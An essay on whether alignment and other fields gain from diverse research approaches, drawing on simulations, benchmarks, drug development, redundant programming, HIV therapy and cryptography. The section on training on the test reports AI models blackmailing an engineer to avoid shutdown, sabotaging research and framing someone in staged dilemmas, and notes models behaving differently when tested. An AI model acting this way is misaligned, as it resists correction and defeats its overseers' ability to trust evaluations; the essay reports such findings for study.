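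The experimental results also concern varied solutions, and the evidence that varied people help is weaker. In a 2009 meta-analysis that Smaldino and colleagues cite, only differences in team members' jobs were consistently associated with better performance. Other differences, including those in gender, race and education, typically had a negative effect or almost none.

### Copying what looks successful

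Evidence in Zollman's model is noisy but unbiased, so a researcher who collects enough of it will learn the truth. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated researchers whose evidence can keep misleading them however much they collect. The simulated world has between three and eight variables, which follow a pattern in some regions and are random noise elsewhere. Each of 20 to 200 researchers runs experiments and fits a theory, which is a small neural network, to the results. The researchers tend to experiment where their theory has already done well, so they may never meet the cases where it fails.

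The simulated researchers also copy parts of each other's theories. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly the researchers preferred to copy theories that appeared successful, along with most other settings, over 2,301 runs. They then compared how well each theory fit the data the researchers had collected (its perceived success) with how well it fit data from the underlying world (its actual success).

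Theories looked better than they were even when researchers did not learn from each other, and the gap grew sharply as the world became more complex. Copying success widened the gap. Communities with a strong preference for copying success had better theories by their own measure, but their actual performance was very slightly worse on average (a correlation of −0.05). Behind this average, the preference correlated with better performance among the worst theories (0.36) and worse performance among the best (−0.57).

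The best theories suffered partly because communities stopped exploring. When the preference for success was strong, researchers working on the same phenomena made predictions only about a quarter as far apart as when it was weak. Even communities whose most-copied members had better theories produced worse top theories than communities that ignored success, with a median error of 88 against 68.

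Whether this trade-off is a bad one depends on what a field needs. Louis and Dubova distinguish problems where the best solution determines the outcome from problems where avoiding failures matters more, and they think copying success suits only the second kind. Alignment could be either. If one working approach would be enough and everyone could adopt it, losing the best theories is the greater harm. If many companies will each deploy whatever approach they have, improving the worst approaches may matter more.

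Louis and Dubova also had a computer search for the social habits that would maximise perceived success. Compared with settings chosen at random, the habits it found put communities at the 81st percentile for perceived success but the 32nd for actual success. They combined strong copying with the most flexible theories allowed, which fit noise as easily as patterns. Real researchers have checks that the simulated ones lack, because they can hold several theories at once and reason about why a theory works as well as how closely it fits. Every researcher in a given run also had the same copying habits, so the simulations don't show what would happen if a minority ignored success.

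### A sudden change in the problem

In the simulations described so far, the best answer stayed the same throughout each run. Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, changed it halfway through. They simulated 100 firms instead of scientists, each making 48 yes-or-no decisions whose value depends on other decisions. A firm changes one decision at a time and keeps the changes that help. When it gets stuck, it can consult a catalogue of practices that several leading firms share, work out how each would suit its own circumstances, and adopt the best one.

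After 200 of the 400 rounds, a shock changes what some or all of the decisions are worth. Almirall and Tucci compared groups that began nearly identical with groups that began very different, and recorded the best result that any firm in each group found:

| Shock | Nearly identical firms | Intermediate | Diverse firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7108 | 0.7278 | 0.7402 |
| A quarter of the landscape changes | 0.7136 | 0.7249 | 0.7340 |
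| All of it changes | 0.7160 | 0.7242 | 0.7317 |

The shock helped the uniform groups and harmed the diverse ones. Nearly identical firms had run out of improvements, and the shock created new ones. They made about 24 successful changes per run with a complete shock, compared with 13 without. Diverse firms were still benefiting from a catalogue of different practices, and the shock destroyed much of its value. The uniform groups' gain is the less secure of the two results, because it disappeared in some landscapes when Almirall and Tucci strictly limited how many decisions a firm could change.

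Diverse groups nevertheless finished ahead in every condition. Even after a complete shock, they did better than uniform groups that had suffered none. A historian who judged diversity by how much each field lost in a crisis would wrongly conclude that it was a weakness, because the diverse field lost more only by starting from a higher level. As with the earlier problem of choosing a measure, the ranking depends on what is measured. Diverse groups rank lower on the change caused by the shock but higher on final performance, which is usually what matters to someone deciding how to spread research effort.

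The shock also made popularity misleading. Immediately after a complete change, 93 per cent of the practices in the catalogue were still common among the leading firms, because firms had not had time to drop practices that no longer worked. Choosing from the catalogue was no better than making random changes of the same size. If a new kind of AI system made an established alignment method useless, people would probably be slow to stop working on that method too.

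Here too, variety fell when firms copied their best neighbour. The share with a distinct set of decisions dropped from 98 to 84 per cent over the second half of a run without a shock. When firms chose from the catalogue instead, the share fell less, from about 98 to 92 per cent, and they ended with better results. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether testing a practice before adopting it preserved the variety.

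### What the models leave out

Rosenstock and colleagues describe simulations like Zollman's as showing what might happen in real communities. Nobody knows which success rates and batch sizes would represent chemistry or alignment, so a figure such as 2 percentage points cannot go into the transport formula. The direction of an effect is more useful, especially when models built in different ways give the same direction, as they do for difficulty. But the models also share assumptions, and matching results are not evidence that those assumptions are correct.

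Smaldino and colleagues list some of these assumptions. In the models they reviewed, people can compare solutions directly, agree on which is better, and want the same thing. Alignment researchers often want different things. Some want more accurate assistants, and others want to prevent an AI takeover. More data would not settle that difference, though it does settle disagreements in the simulations.

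Zollman's model also includes a safe fallback, an old method that everyone knows works half the time. He acknowledges this assumption and writes that another model without it leads to a similar conclusion. Alignment has no approach with a known success rate on the systems people worry about most, and all its current approaches could fail together because of an assumption they share. In that case, having more methods to choose from would not help, however long researchers kept testing them.

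None of these simulations includes a target that reacts. A treatment in Zollman's model does not become less effective when doctors rely on it, and Almirall and Tucci's shock comes at a fixed time regardless of what the firms do. But a computer attacker has a reason to study whichever defence most people use. Against such an opponent, agreeing on the best method could be a mistake, although such agreement counts as success in these models. The nearest equivalent that Rosenstock and colleagues mention is a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, in which some members of the community only want to win the others over to their own view. In that model, better-connected communities did better, the reverse of Zollman's result. However, the manipulators changed only what researchers believed, not how well the methods worked.

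In these models, researchers can also test the thing they care about. Suppose that in Zollman's model the new method would succeed 51 per cent of the time on the real problem, but researchers can test it only on a stand-in, where it succeeds 49 per cent of the time. If they treat the stand-in results as results on the real problem, each extra batch will tend to push them towards the old method. A cycle and a complete network will both almost certainly settle on the wrong answer, though the cycle will take longer. Stubborn researchers would delay the mistake without correcting it, unless someone found a stand-in with different faults. Without any stand-in, researchers would have no evidence to change their minds, so the community would keep the mix of methods it started with. It would gain from that mix only if the methods could work together, like the two coatings on the space probe.

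## How fast and how reliably a field learns that it is wrong

The speed of feedback is separate from its reliability, which is how closely the evidence tracks whether an approach works. A test can give results within an afternoon and still lead researchers to the wrong method. Slow feedback and unreliable feedback change the value of diversity in opposite directions, even though both seem like reasons for caution.

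Slow feedback makes it more valuable to try approaches in parallel. Suppose one of five approaches works. If a trustworthy test takes a week, testing all five at once instead of one after another saves at most four weeks. If the test takes eight years, parallel testing saves up to 32 years, provided the field can wait eight years for a result. But if the test is no better than chance, testing all five leaves researchers no better off than picking one at random, however quickly the results arrive.

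### What a better test is worth

A short formula shows how much reliability matters. Each approach has a true quality, meaning how well it would work on the problem that researchers care about, and these qualities have a standard deviation of σ. Researchers see only a test score, which has a correlation of r with quality. If scores and qualities are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and average quality rises in a straight line with the score), an approach that scores t standard deviations above average is on average rσt better than a typical approach. Researchers who pick the highest scorer among n approaches can therefore expect to gain, compared with picking at random:

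`expected gain = r × σ × E[max of n standard normals]`

The last term is the average top score, which is 0 for one approach, 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The table gives the expected gain as a multiple of σ.

| Correlation of test with quality | 2 approaches | 5 approaches | 10 approaches | 100 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
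| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 1.23 | 2.01 |

The gain is 1.16rσ with five approaches and 1.54rσ with ten, so going from five to ten raises it by about a third. Doubling r doubles the gain. To double it without raising r, a field with five approaches would need about 60, and each would then have a twelfth of the staff.

In the formula, σ represents the differences between approaches. Approaches that share an assumption tend to succeed or fail together, so their qualities vary little and σ is small. Three very different methods with a σ of 1 gain more (0.85r) than ten variants of one method with a σ of 0.5 (0.77r).

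Because the terms multiply, the benefit of adding approaches is proportional to r. Going from two approaches to ten adds 0.78σ when r is 0.8 and 0.20σ when r is 0.2. If a comparator field's tests were four times as reliable as alignment's, and the fields were otherwise alike, alignment would get a quarter of the benefit from the same increase in approaches.

Drug development may have suffered from this. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) tried to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though the industry's tools improved enormously. For example, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800 times during the 1980s and 1990s. Their model also uses joint normal distributions, but its companies pass every candidate that scores above a threshold, and very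 few candidates would succeed in patients. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation between the test and the result in patients by 0.1 improved the companies' choices more than screening ten times as many molecules. When the correlation was very low, even a much larger increase in screening barely helped.

Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that good laboratory models of a disease lead to good treatments, after which companies have less reason to work on that disease. The diseases that remain would then be the ones with poor models. Their calculations show that a small fall in the quality of tests could cancel large gains in efficiency, but not that this has happened.

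### Errors that repetition does not remove

Averaging repeated runs of a test reduces random noise but does not correct a systematic flaw. Scannell and Bosley therefore separate a test's consistency from its predictive validity, which is how well its results would predict the outcome if researchers had unlimited data. Suppose that half the variance in a test's scores is noise, and that without the noise the scores would have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. The correlation is then about 0.35 for one run, 0.45 for the average of four runs, and just under 0.5 for the average of a hundred. More runs cannot raise it above 0.5. The small batches in Zollman's model cause random noise, which more runs would average out.

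To get past 0.5, researchers need a test with different flaws. In Scannell and Bosley's model, adding a second test can make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first test but only weakly with the outcome. Agreement between tests is therefore poor evidence that either is valid. Spelda and Stritecky (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, recommend keeping AI tests diverse by making scores on each one hard to predict from existing evaluations. But random scores are also hard to predict, so a new test must also be related to the outcome.

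The formula can also fail when a test occasionally makes very large errors. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), a paper on the limits of machine learning, cites work on how the effect of optimising a proxy too hard depends on how often the proxy and the real goal disagree by a very large amount. If such disagreements are frequent enough, further optimisation can cause harm, where otherwise it would only stop helping.

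In an invented example, a test measures quality perfectly, except that one time in a hundred a bug gives an approach the top score regardless of its quality. With five approaches, the chance that the winner's score is due to the bug is 5 per cent, and the expected gain is 1.11σ. With a hundred approaches, that chance rises to 63 per cent and the expected gain falls to 0.92σ. Researchers would therefore do better with five approaches, although under the original formula a hundred would more than double the gain.

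### Benchmarks in machine learning

Machine learning is the usual example of a field with fast feedback, because its researchers compete on benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes four parts of a benchmark: something to predict, a shared dataset split into training and evaluation examples, a measure such as accuracy, and a public leaderboard.

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the history of AI research from 1956 to 2021 through archives, 45 interviews and an analysis of 90,000 papers. For the first three decades, the field had many approaches and no accepted way to choose between them. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell imitated human problem-solving, John McCarthy relied on formal logic, Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple modules, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons. They disagreed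 about what a good theory would look like, and their computers could handle only toy problems such as puzzles. Officials at DARPA, the US military agency that funded much of the work, lacked the expertise to assess it, and some judged progress partly by how nervous the speakers seemed.

In 1985, after funding had collapsed, the DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed a contest. Teams would transcribe recordings that were new to their systems, the most accurate would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN, of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model won decisively.

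Benchmarks then spread through the field, and for about two decades several families of methods developed side by side, including decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks. In the formula's terms, n was large throughout, while r was small before the contests and larger afterwards. AI research progressed much faster after the contests, as the formula would predict, but computers and datasets also improved, so the comparison does not show how much of the speedup came from better tests.

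The variety declined after a neural network called AlexNet won a 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, by a wide margin. From 2013, papers on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) multiplied, while work on the other families stagnated. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarking, because when a paper's value depends on having the best score, the safest career choice is to make small changes to the leading method. They also attribute it to large technology companies, which had the data and computing power that deep learning needed.

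AlexNet's history also shows the risk of following a leaderboard too strictly. Its design was nearly the same as a 1989 network's, but it was much larger and ran on graphics processors. In the early 2000s, neural networks were out of favour because they were slow and difficult to train, and a funder who backed only the leading methods would have dropped them. Benchmarks may have correctly measured what worked on the computers of the day, but they were a poor guide to what would work on later ones. Benchmarks later helped neural networks recover, though. The researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning carried a stigma, and that minds began to change only after striking results on a widely understood benchmark.

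*Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) attributes most of machine learning's speed to frictionless reproducibility, Donoho's term for the combination of shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun, and public contests. Researchers who have all three can rerun or modify another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. Without shared data, they have no common basis for comparison, and without a contest, they have no agreed task to improve on. Without shared code, they cannot build on the winner's work, which was a problem with Netflix's million-dollar contest.

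Donoho thinks that other methods could have taken deep learning's place with the same investment, and he cites evidence that a different architecture could have matched AlexNet's result. Koch and Peterson are more doubtful, because the other families of methods could not make as much use of graphics processors and large datasets. Nobody spent comparable sums on an alternative, so we cannot tell from the historical record who is right. If Donoho is, the success of deep learning is weak evidence for concentrating on a leading approach, since a different leader might have done as well. If Koch and Peterson are right, the contests did find the most accurate method, but the field gave up qualities that the contests did not measure, such as how well people can explain a model's decisions.

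### How reliable the benchmarks were

Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reviews evidence that models which did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image datasets too. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main architectures on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures differed between datasets, but researchers need only the ranking to choose between approaches.

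*Position* (2026) argues that machine learning should judge papers by their ideas instead of their scores. It cites benchmark studies in which the winner often depended on the choice of test set, and chance differences between training runs could be larger than the reported improvement. Benchmarks may still rank very different architectures consistently, even if they cannot separate close rivals. But as in drug development, agreement between image datasets does not show that any of them predicts how useful a model will be outside them.

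Hardt thinks the old stability ended with the move to language models. These models train on much of the internet, so a weaker model can outscore a stronger one because it has seen more material like the test. Benchmarks now also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) found little attention to whether many of the benchmarks that model developers highlight measure what they are supposed to. Many are presented as broad measures of knowledge or reasoning but consist mostly of science and mathematics questions. A comparison with machine learning should therefore specify the period, because the field's feedback was more reliable in 2015 than it is now.

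### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth, who studied how feedback shapes people's intuitions, distinguished kind environments, which give learners accurate, reliable feedback, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or biased, as summarised in Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). His example of a kind environment is weather forecasting, where forecasters know a lot about how weather develops and soon find out whether they were right. Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019) draws on a later paper by Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer, which separates the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they use it, and calls an environment kind when the two match.

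One of Hogarth's examples of a wicked environment is a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before patients had symptoms. He examined patients' tongues with his fingers, and those he picked out repeatedly fell ill because he was spreading the disease with his hands. His feedback was quick and consistent, and each new case made him more confident in a method that was harming people. He might have discovered his error by comparing his patients with those of a doctor who washed his hands, but not by seeing more patients.

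A learning environment is kind when people learn from the same sort of problems they want to draw conclusions about, and wicked when they don't. ImageNet provided a kind environment because its test photographs came from the same collection as its training photographs. Early AI research produced results quickly, but its environment was wicked because researchers learned from toy problems and wanted to draw conclusions about general intelligence.

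An analyst can measure how fast a field learns that it is wrong by recording how long researchers worked on each failed approach before they had good evidence of the failure. Measuring reliability requires early test results and final outcomes for the same approaches. Having both is rare even in drug development, because companies abandon most candidates before testing them in patients. The remaining candidates all did well on the early tests, so the correlation between their early results and final outcomes usually understates how well those tests predict success across all candidates.

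| Field | Speed of feedback | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, 1956 to mid-1980s | Fast on toy problems | Low for harder problems |
| Image recognition in the 2010s | Fast | High for ranking architectures on other image datasets |
| Drug development | Fast in the laboratory, years in patients | Often low in the laboratory, much higher in late trials |
| Alignment, late 2026 | Fast on proxies, none on future systems | Mixed between proxies, unknown for future systems |

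### Training on the test in alignment

Alignment researchers can retrain a model and quickly measure how often it misbehaves in staged situations, but they cannot yet observe whether a far more capable system would turn against people given a real opportunity. A method that works on one proxy for that outcome may not work even on another proxy.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated transcripts in which an AI faced similar dilemmas and behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Transcripts in which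 the AI also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1 per cent.

The problem looked almost solved on those tests, but training on dilemmas similar to them did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

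A different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, produced the same improvement on the original tests with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 85 million. The resulting model also misbehaved least overall on an automated audit. Comparing the two datasets only by their best scores on the original tests would have shown a tie. The audit could reveal a difference between them because neither dataset resembled it.

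Training on cases like the test had made the test less reliable, because a low score no longer implied good behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The audits are proxies too, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might still act harmfully in situations that neither the tests nor the audits cover. A system that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it.

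A related experiment shows why good behaviour in training doesn't establish which values a model has. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents came first. A test using situations like those in the alignment training might give both models the same score.

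### Whether experiments on present models mislead

Kutasov and colleagues think experiments on present models are informative about later ones. Anthropic has applied their methods to every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, and the researchers expect further scaling to keep working. But they caution that most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models, that they have not systematically studied how the methods scale, and that the methods may become less effective as models become more capable.

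The opposite view is older than alignment research. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, called it "the fallacy of the first step" to assume that success on a toy problem puts a field on the path to general intelligence. Many early rule-based programs did work on toy problems but fail on harder ones, because the number of possibilities they had to consider grew exponentially. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about alignment, argued similarly about safety that researchers can train and test a system only in conditions where its failures are survivable, so good behaviour there would have to carry over to very different, dangerous conditions.

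Hardt gives a more technical reason to expect feedback to get worse. As models overtake the people who evaluate them, researchers have fewer ways to test them. They can use other models as judges, but those judges favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct some of this bias with a small number of human judgements. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

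The history of AI only partly supports the pessimists. Rosenblatt's neural networks were also toy systems, and in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest kind could not solve a class of easy problems. Descendants of those networks now dominate the field. Early experiments therefore misled researchers in both directions, making rule-based systems look more promising than they were and neural networks less promising. A low r produces such errors, which is a reason not to abandon an alignment approach just because it does badly on present models.

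To choose between approaches, the optimists only need the methods that work better on one generation of models to work better on the next, even if failure rates change. Rankings of architectures held up in this way across image datasets. Researchers could check this by running the same alignment methods on successive generations of models and comparing the rankings. A stable ranking would be evidence that r is high for steps of ordinary size. It would be weaker evidence about a step to systems that human evaluators can no longer judge, and it would not help if every method tested failed there.

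## Targets that resist being studied or controlled

A ranking of alignment methods that had stayed stable over several generations of models could still change if later models responded to the methods. Photographs do not become harder to classify because somebody builds a good classifier, but some fields study things that change in response to what researchers do. In those fields, a method can stop working because people use it.

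A target can resist control without intending to, as a virus does when it adapts to a drug. A virus therefore belongs between a protein, which stays the same however people study it, and a cipher, which intelligent attackers try to break.

| Target | Example | What happens to a method that works | What diversity is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | A protein | It keeps working | Finding the best method, after which the field can converge |
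| Adapts without intent | A virus | It stops working as resistant variants spread | Using several methods at once, so that no single change defeats them all |
| Has an intelligent opponent | A cipher | It works until an attacker finds a flaw | Having a replacement that does not share the flaw |

An analyst can place a field on this scale by checking whether a method's success rate falls as more people use it. A fall might have another cause, such as people applying the method to harder cases, so it helps to compare the method with an equally old one that few people use. Opponents, unlike viruses, can also plan ahead. They may behave well while people are watching, or keep quiet about a method's flaw until the defender depends on that method.

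### Best attempts and weakest points

The effect of diversity also depends on whether a field needs one success or has to avoid every failure. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) drew this distinction for public goods, which benefit everyone in a community. The supply of a best-shot good depends on the largest individual contribution, and that of a weakest-link good on the smallest. Looking for a drug is a best-shot problem, because if one of five candidates cures the disease, the only loss from the other four is time and money. Building a dyke is a weakest-link problem, because the sea comes in over the lowest stretch however high the rest is.

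Suppose five companies each deploy an AI system, and any alignment method has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If all five use the same method, there is a 90 per cent chance that no system fails. If they use five methods that fail independently, that chance drops to 59 per cent (0.9⁵), although the average number of failures is the same. Using different methods is therefore worse if a single failure would be a catastrophe, but better if the world can cope as long as some of the systems still work, because the chance that all five fail falls from 10 per cent to 0.001 per cent. It may therefore be best for a field to have many approaches while researchers are searching for a good method, and few once companies are using one.

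Weak points matter more when an intelligent opponent is looking for them. Bad weather hits every part of a house, but a burglar looks for the unlocked window. A second entrance gives the burglar another chance to get in, even if its lock is a different make. A safe behind the front door adds protection, because the burglar has to defeat both. So before counting a new alignment method as protection, we have to know whether an attacker would have to defeat both it and the existing methods or could choose which to attack.

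Hirshleifer also compared how much of each good people supply voluntarily. Undersupply is milder for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods, where contributions add up, and worse for best-shot goods. With a weakest-link good, people who neglect their own stretch of the dyke flood themselves along with everyone else. A search has the incentive problem that Zollman noted for explorers, so unpopular approaches are likely to attract too few volunteers where they would be most useful.

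### How shared failures reduce the benefit

Suppose that three approaches each have a 0.3 chance of working. If they are independent, all three fail with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, so the chance that at least one works is 0.657. If all three rest on one assumption and share its fate, the chance is 0.3, the same as for a single approach. In between, there may be some probability s that the approaches share one fate, and otherwise they are independent. With n approaches that each have a chance p of working:

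`chance that at least one works = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)`

| Probability of a shared fate (s) | 1 approach | 3 approaches | 10 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When half the risk is shared, three approaches give a chance of success of about 0.48, less than the 0.51 from two independent ones. An unlimited number of approaches with this overlap would give only 0.65. Replacing one of the three with a fully independent approach raises the chance to 0.58, slightly more than adding two more of the same kind to the original three would.

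Shared failures do even more damage to a layered defence. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Even a slight correlation removes most of the protection. With the correlation s at only 1 per cent, all ten fail together about once in a thousand times, which is ten million times as often as under independence.

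### Independently written programs

Some software engineers hoped to get independent failures by keeping programmers apart. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases.

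Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The shared faults appeared at both universities, so they did not come from one teacher or one group of friends. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, and some did so by measuring the angle at one of the points. That angle is 180 degrees if the point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these values. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, in which case separate teams will tend to make mistakes in the same places.

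Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students sharply criticized the experiment. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs in their own study, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, and that the critics had published no test of independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, did test independence and also rejected it.

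Voting still reduced failures. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three, about 17 times lower. If the versions had failed independently at their recorded rates, groups of three would have failed about once in a million cases, instead of 40 times. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the system's reliability.

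In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had not blamed theirs on ambiguity.

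The source of the variety matters too. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested AI-written programs for 224 problems. Groups of three or five programs improved reliability less than half as much as they would have if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent as much when one model had written the whole group. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming languages or prompts. Using different languages made the programs look very different but did little to make them fail on different inputs.

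Alignment researchers could measure shared failures in the same way. Suppose two monitoring methods each miss 10 of the same 100 staged attacks. If they fail independently, about one attack (10 × 10 / 100) should get past both. If seven get past both, adding the second method raises the number of attacks caught from 90 to only 93, instead of 99. Researchers would learn more about diversity from a test like this than from a list of how the methods differ, although the test covers only the kinds of attack they can stage.

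### Drug resistance in HIV

Unlike the programs in these experiments, which did not change in response to voting, HIV changes in response to drugs. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?* reports that the first randomised trial of an HIV drug, published in 1987, lasted 24 weeks. One of the 145 patients who took AZT died, compared with 19 of the 137 who took a placebo. The result was right for those 24 weeks, but the trial was too short to show that the virus would soon become resistant and that most patients would fall ill again.

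Doctors began to combine drugs, at first from a single class called NRTIs. *Drug resistance reversal* reports that resistance still evolved quickly in almost all cases, whether patients took one, two or even three NRTIs. Resistance became much less common after the mid-1990s, when doctors could combine NRTIs with a drug from another class, and three drugs from two classes usually worked. The newer drugs may also have been stronger, so this is not a clean test of diversity, but adding more drugs from the same class clearly wasn't enough.

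Using different drugs at the same time makes it harder for a virus to develop resistance. Suppose one virus in a million resists any given drug, and resistance to one drug doesn't help against the others. The virus can overcome three drugs one at a time if doctors give them in sequence, but only one virus in a billion billion resists all three together. In practice, triple therapy has drastically reduced resistance without eliminating it, as *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* explains. Resistance sometimes evolves after years of successful treatment, often one mutation at a time. One possible reason is that drug levels vary over time or between parts of the body, so some viruses face fewer than three drugs.

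Transient diversity would have been a bad policy for HIV treatment. If doctors had tested every drug, chosen the best one and given it alone, the virus would have become resistant to it.

### Post-quantum cryptography

Cryptographers plan for intelligent opponents. Much of the public-key cryptography in use relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, and although no such machine exists yet, the US standards agency NIST has been looking for replacements since 2016. NIST's *Fourth Round Status Report* (2025) describes the process as public and "competition-like". Researchers propose algorithms and try to break each other's proposals. The candidates come from several families of mathematics:

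| Mathematical family | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Structured lattices | ML-KEM | Main standard for general encryption, 2024 |
| Error-correcting codes | HQC | Chosen in 2025 as the backup to ML-KEM |
| Isogenies (maps between curves) | SIKE | Broken in 2022 |
| Hash functions | SPHINCS+ | Backup standard for digital signatures |

SIKE was based on a 2011 design called SIDH, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a public channel. Each person takes a secret path through a network of mathematical curves and publishes the curve where the path ends, along with some extra points the other person needs to complete the exchange. There are too many possible paths for an attacker to guess a whole one. In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru (2023) used the extra points and a 1997 theorem to check guesses about part of the path. This lets an attacker recover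 the path piece by piece, with only a few guesses for each.

NIST had moved SIKE into the fourth round of the contest on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, a post on NIST's online forum, *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), relayed the news that the attack had broken SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. Castryck and Decru later reported breaking the lowest level in 10 minutes and the highest in 3 hours 15 minutes.

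This attack broke SIKE at every security level, so its four versions counted as one approach against it. Other isogeny-based designs, such as CSIDH, survived because they lack the features the attack needs. A list of mathematical families would have grouped CSIDH with SIKE, although the attack broke only one of them.

SIKE's history also shows that surviving many attacks is weak evidence of safety if nobody has tried the right one. SIDH had survived 11 years of study, even though the theorem behind the attack that broke it was already 14 years old when SIDH appeared. Feisty Duck's *The End of SIDH and SIKE* notes that another candidate, the signature scheme Rainbow, had also been broken a few months earlier.

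NIST (2025) chose HQC as a backup to ML-KEM because the two rest on different mathematics. HQC needs more computing resources, and NIST still recommends ML-KEM for general use. It expects to finish the HQC standard in 2027. For signatures, SecurityWeek describes SPHINCS+ as larger and slower than the other standards but useful because its mathematics is different. NIST thus chose a leading algorithm and accepted a less efficient alternative that would probably still be secure if the leading one were broken.

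How much protection a backup gives depends on how people use it. If half the internet used ML-KEM and the other half used HQC, an attacker who broke either one could read half the traffic. If everyone uses ML-KEM and keeps HQC in reserve, an attacker who breaks ML-KEM can read everything until people switch. If every message needed both, the attacker would have to break both, but every message would take more computation.

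AI has recently made cryptographic flaws easier to find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with one of the company's models, that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. No live system was affected. Such attacks are easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. Cryptographers can therefore get very reliable evidence that an algorithm has failed, but they have no comparable evidence that it is safe.

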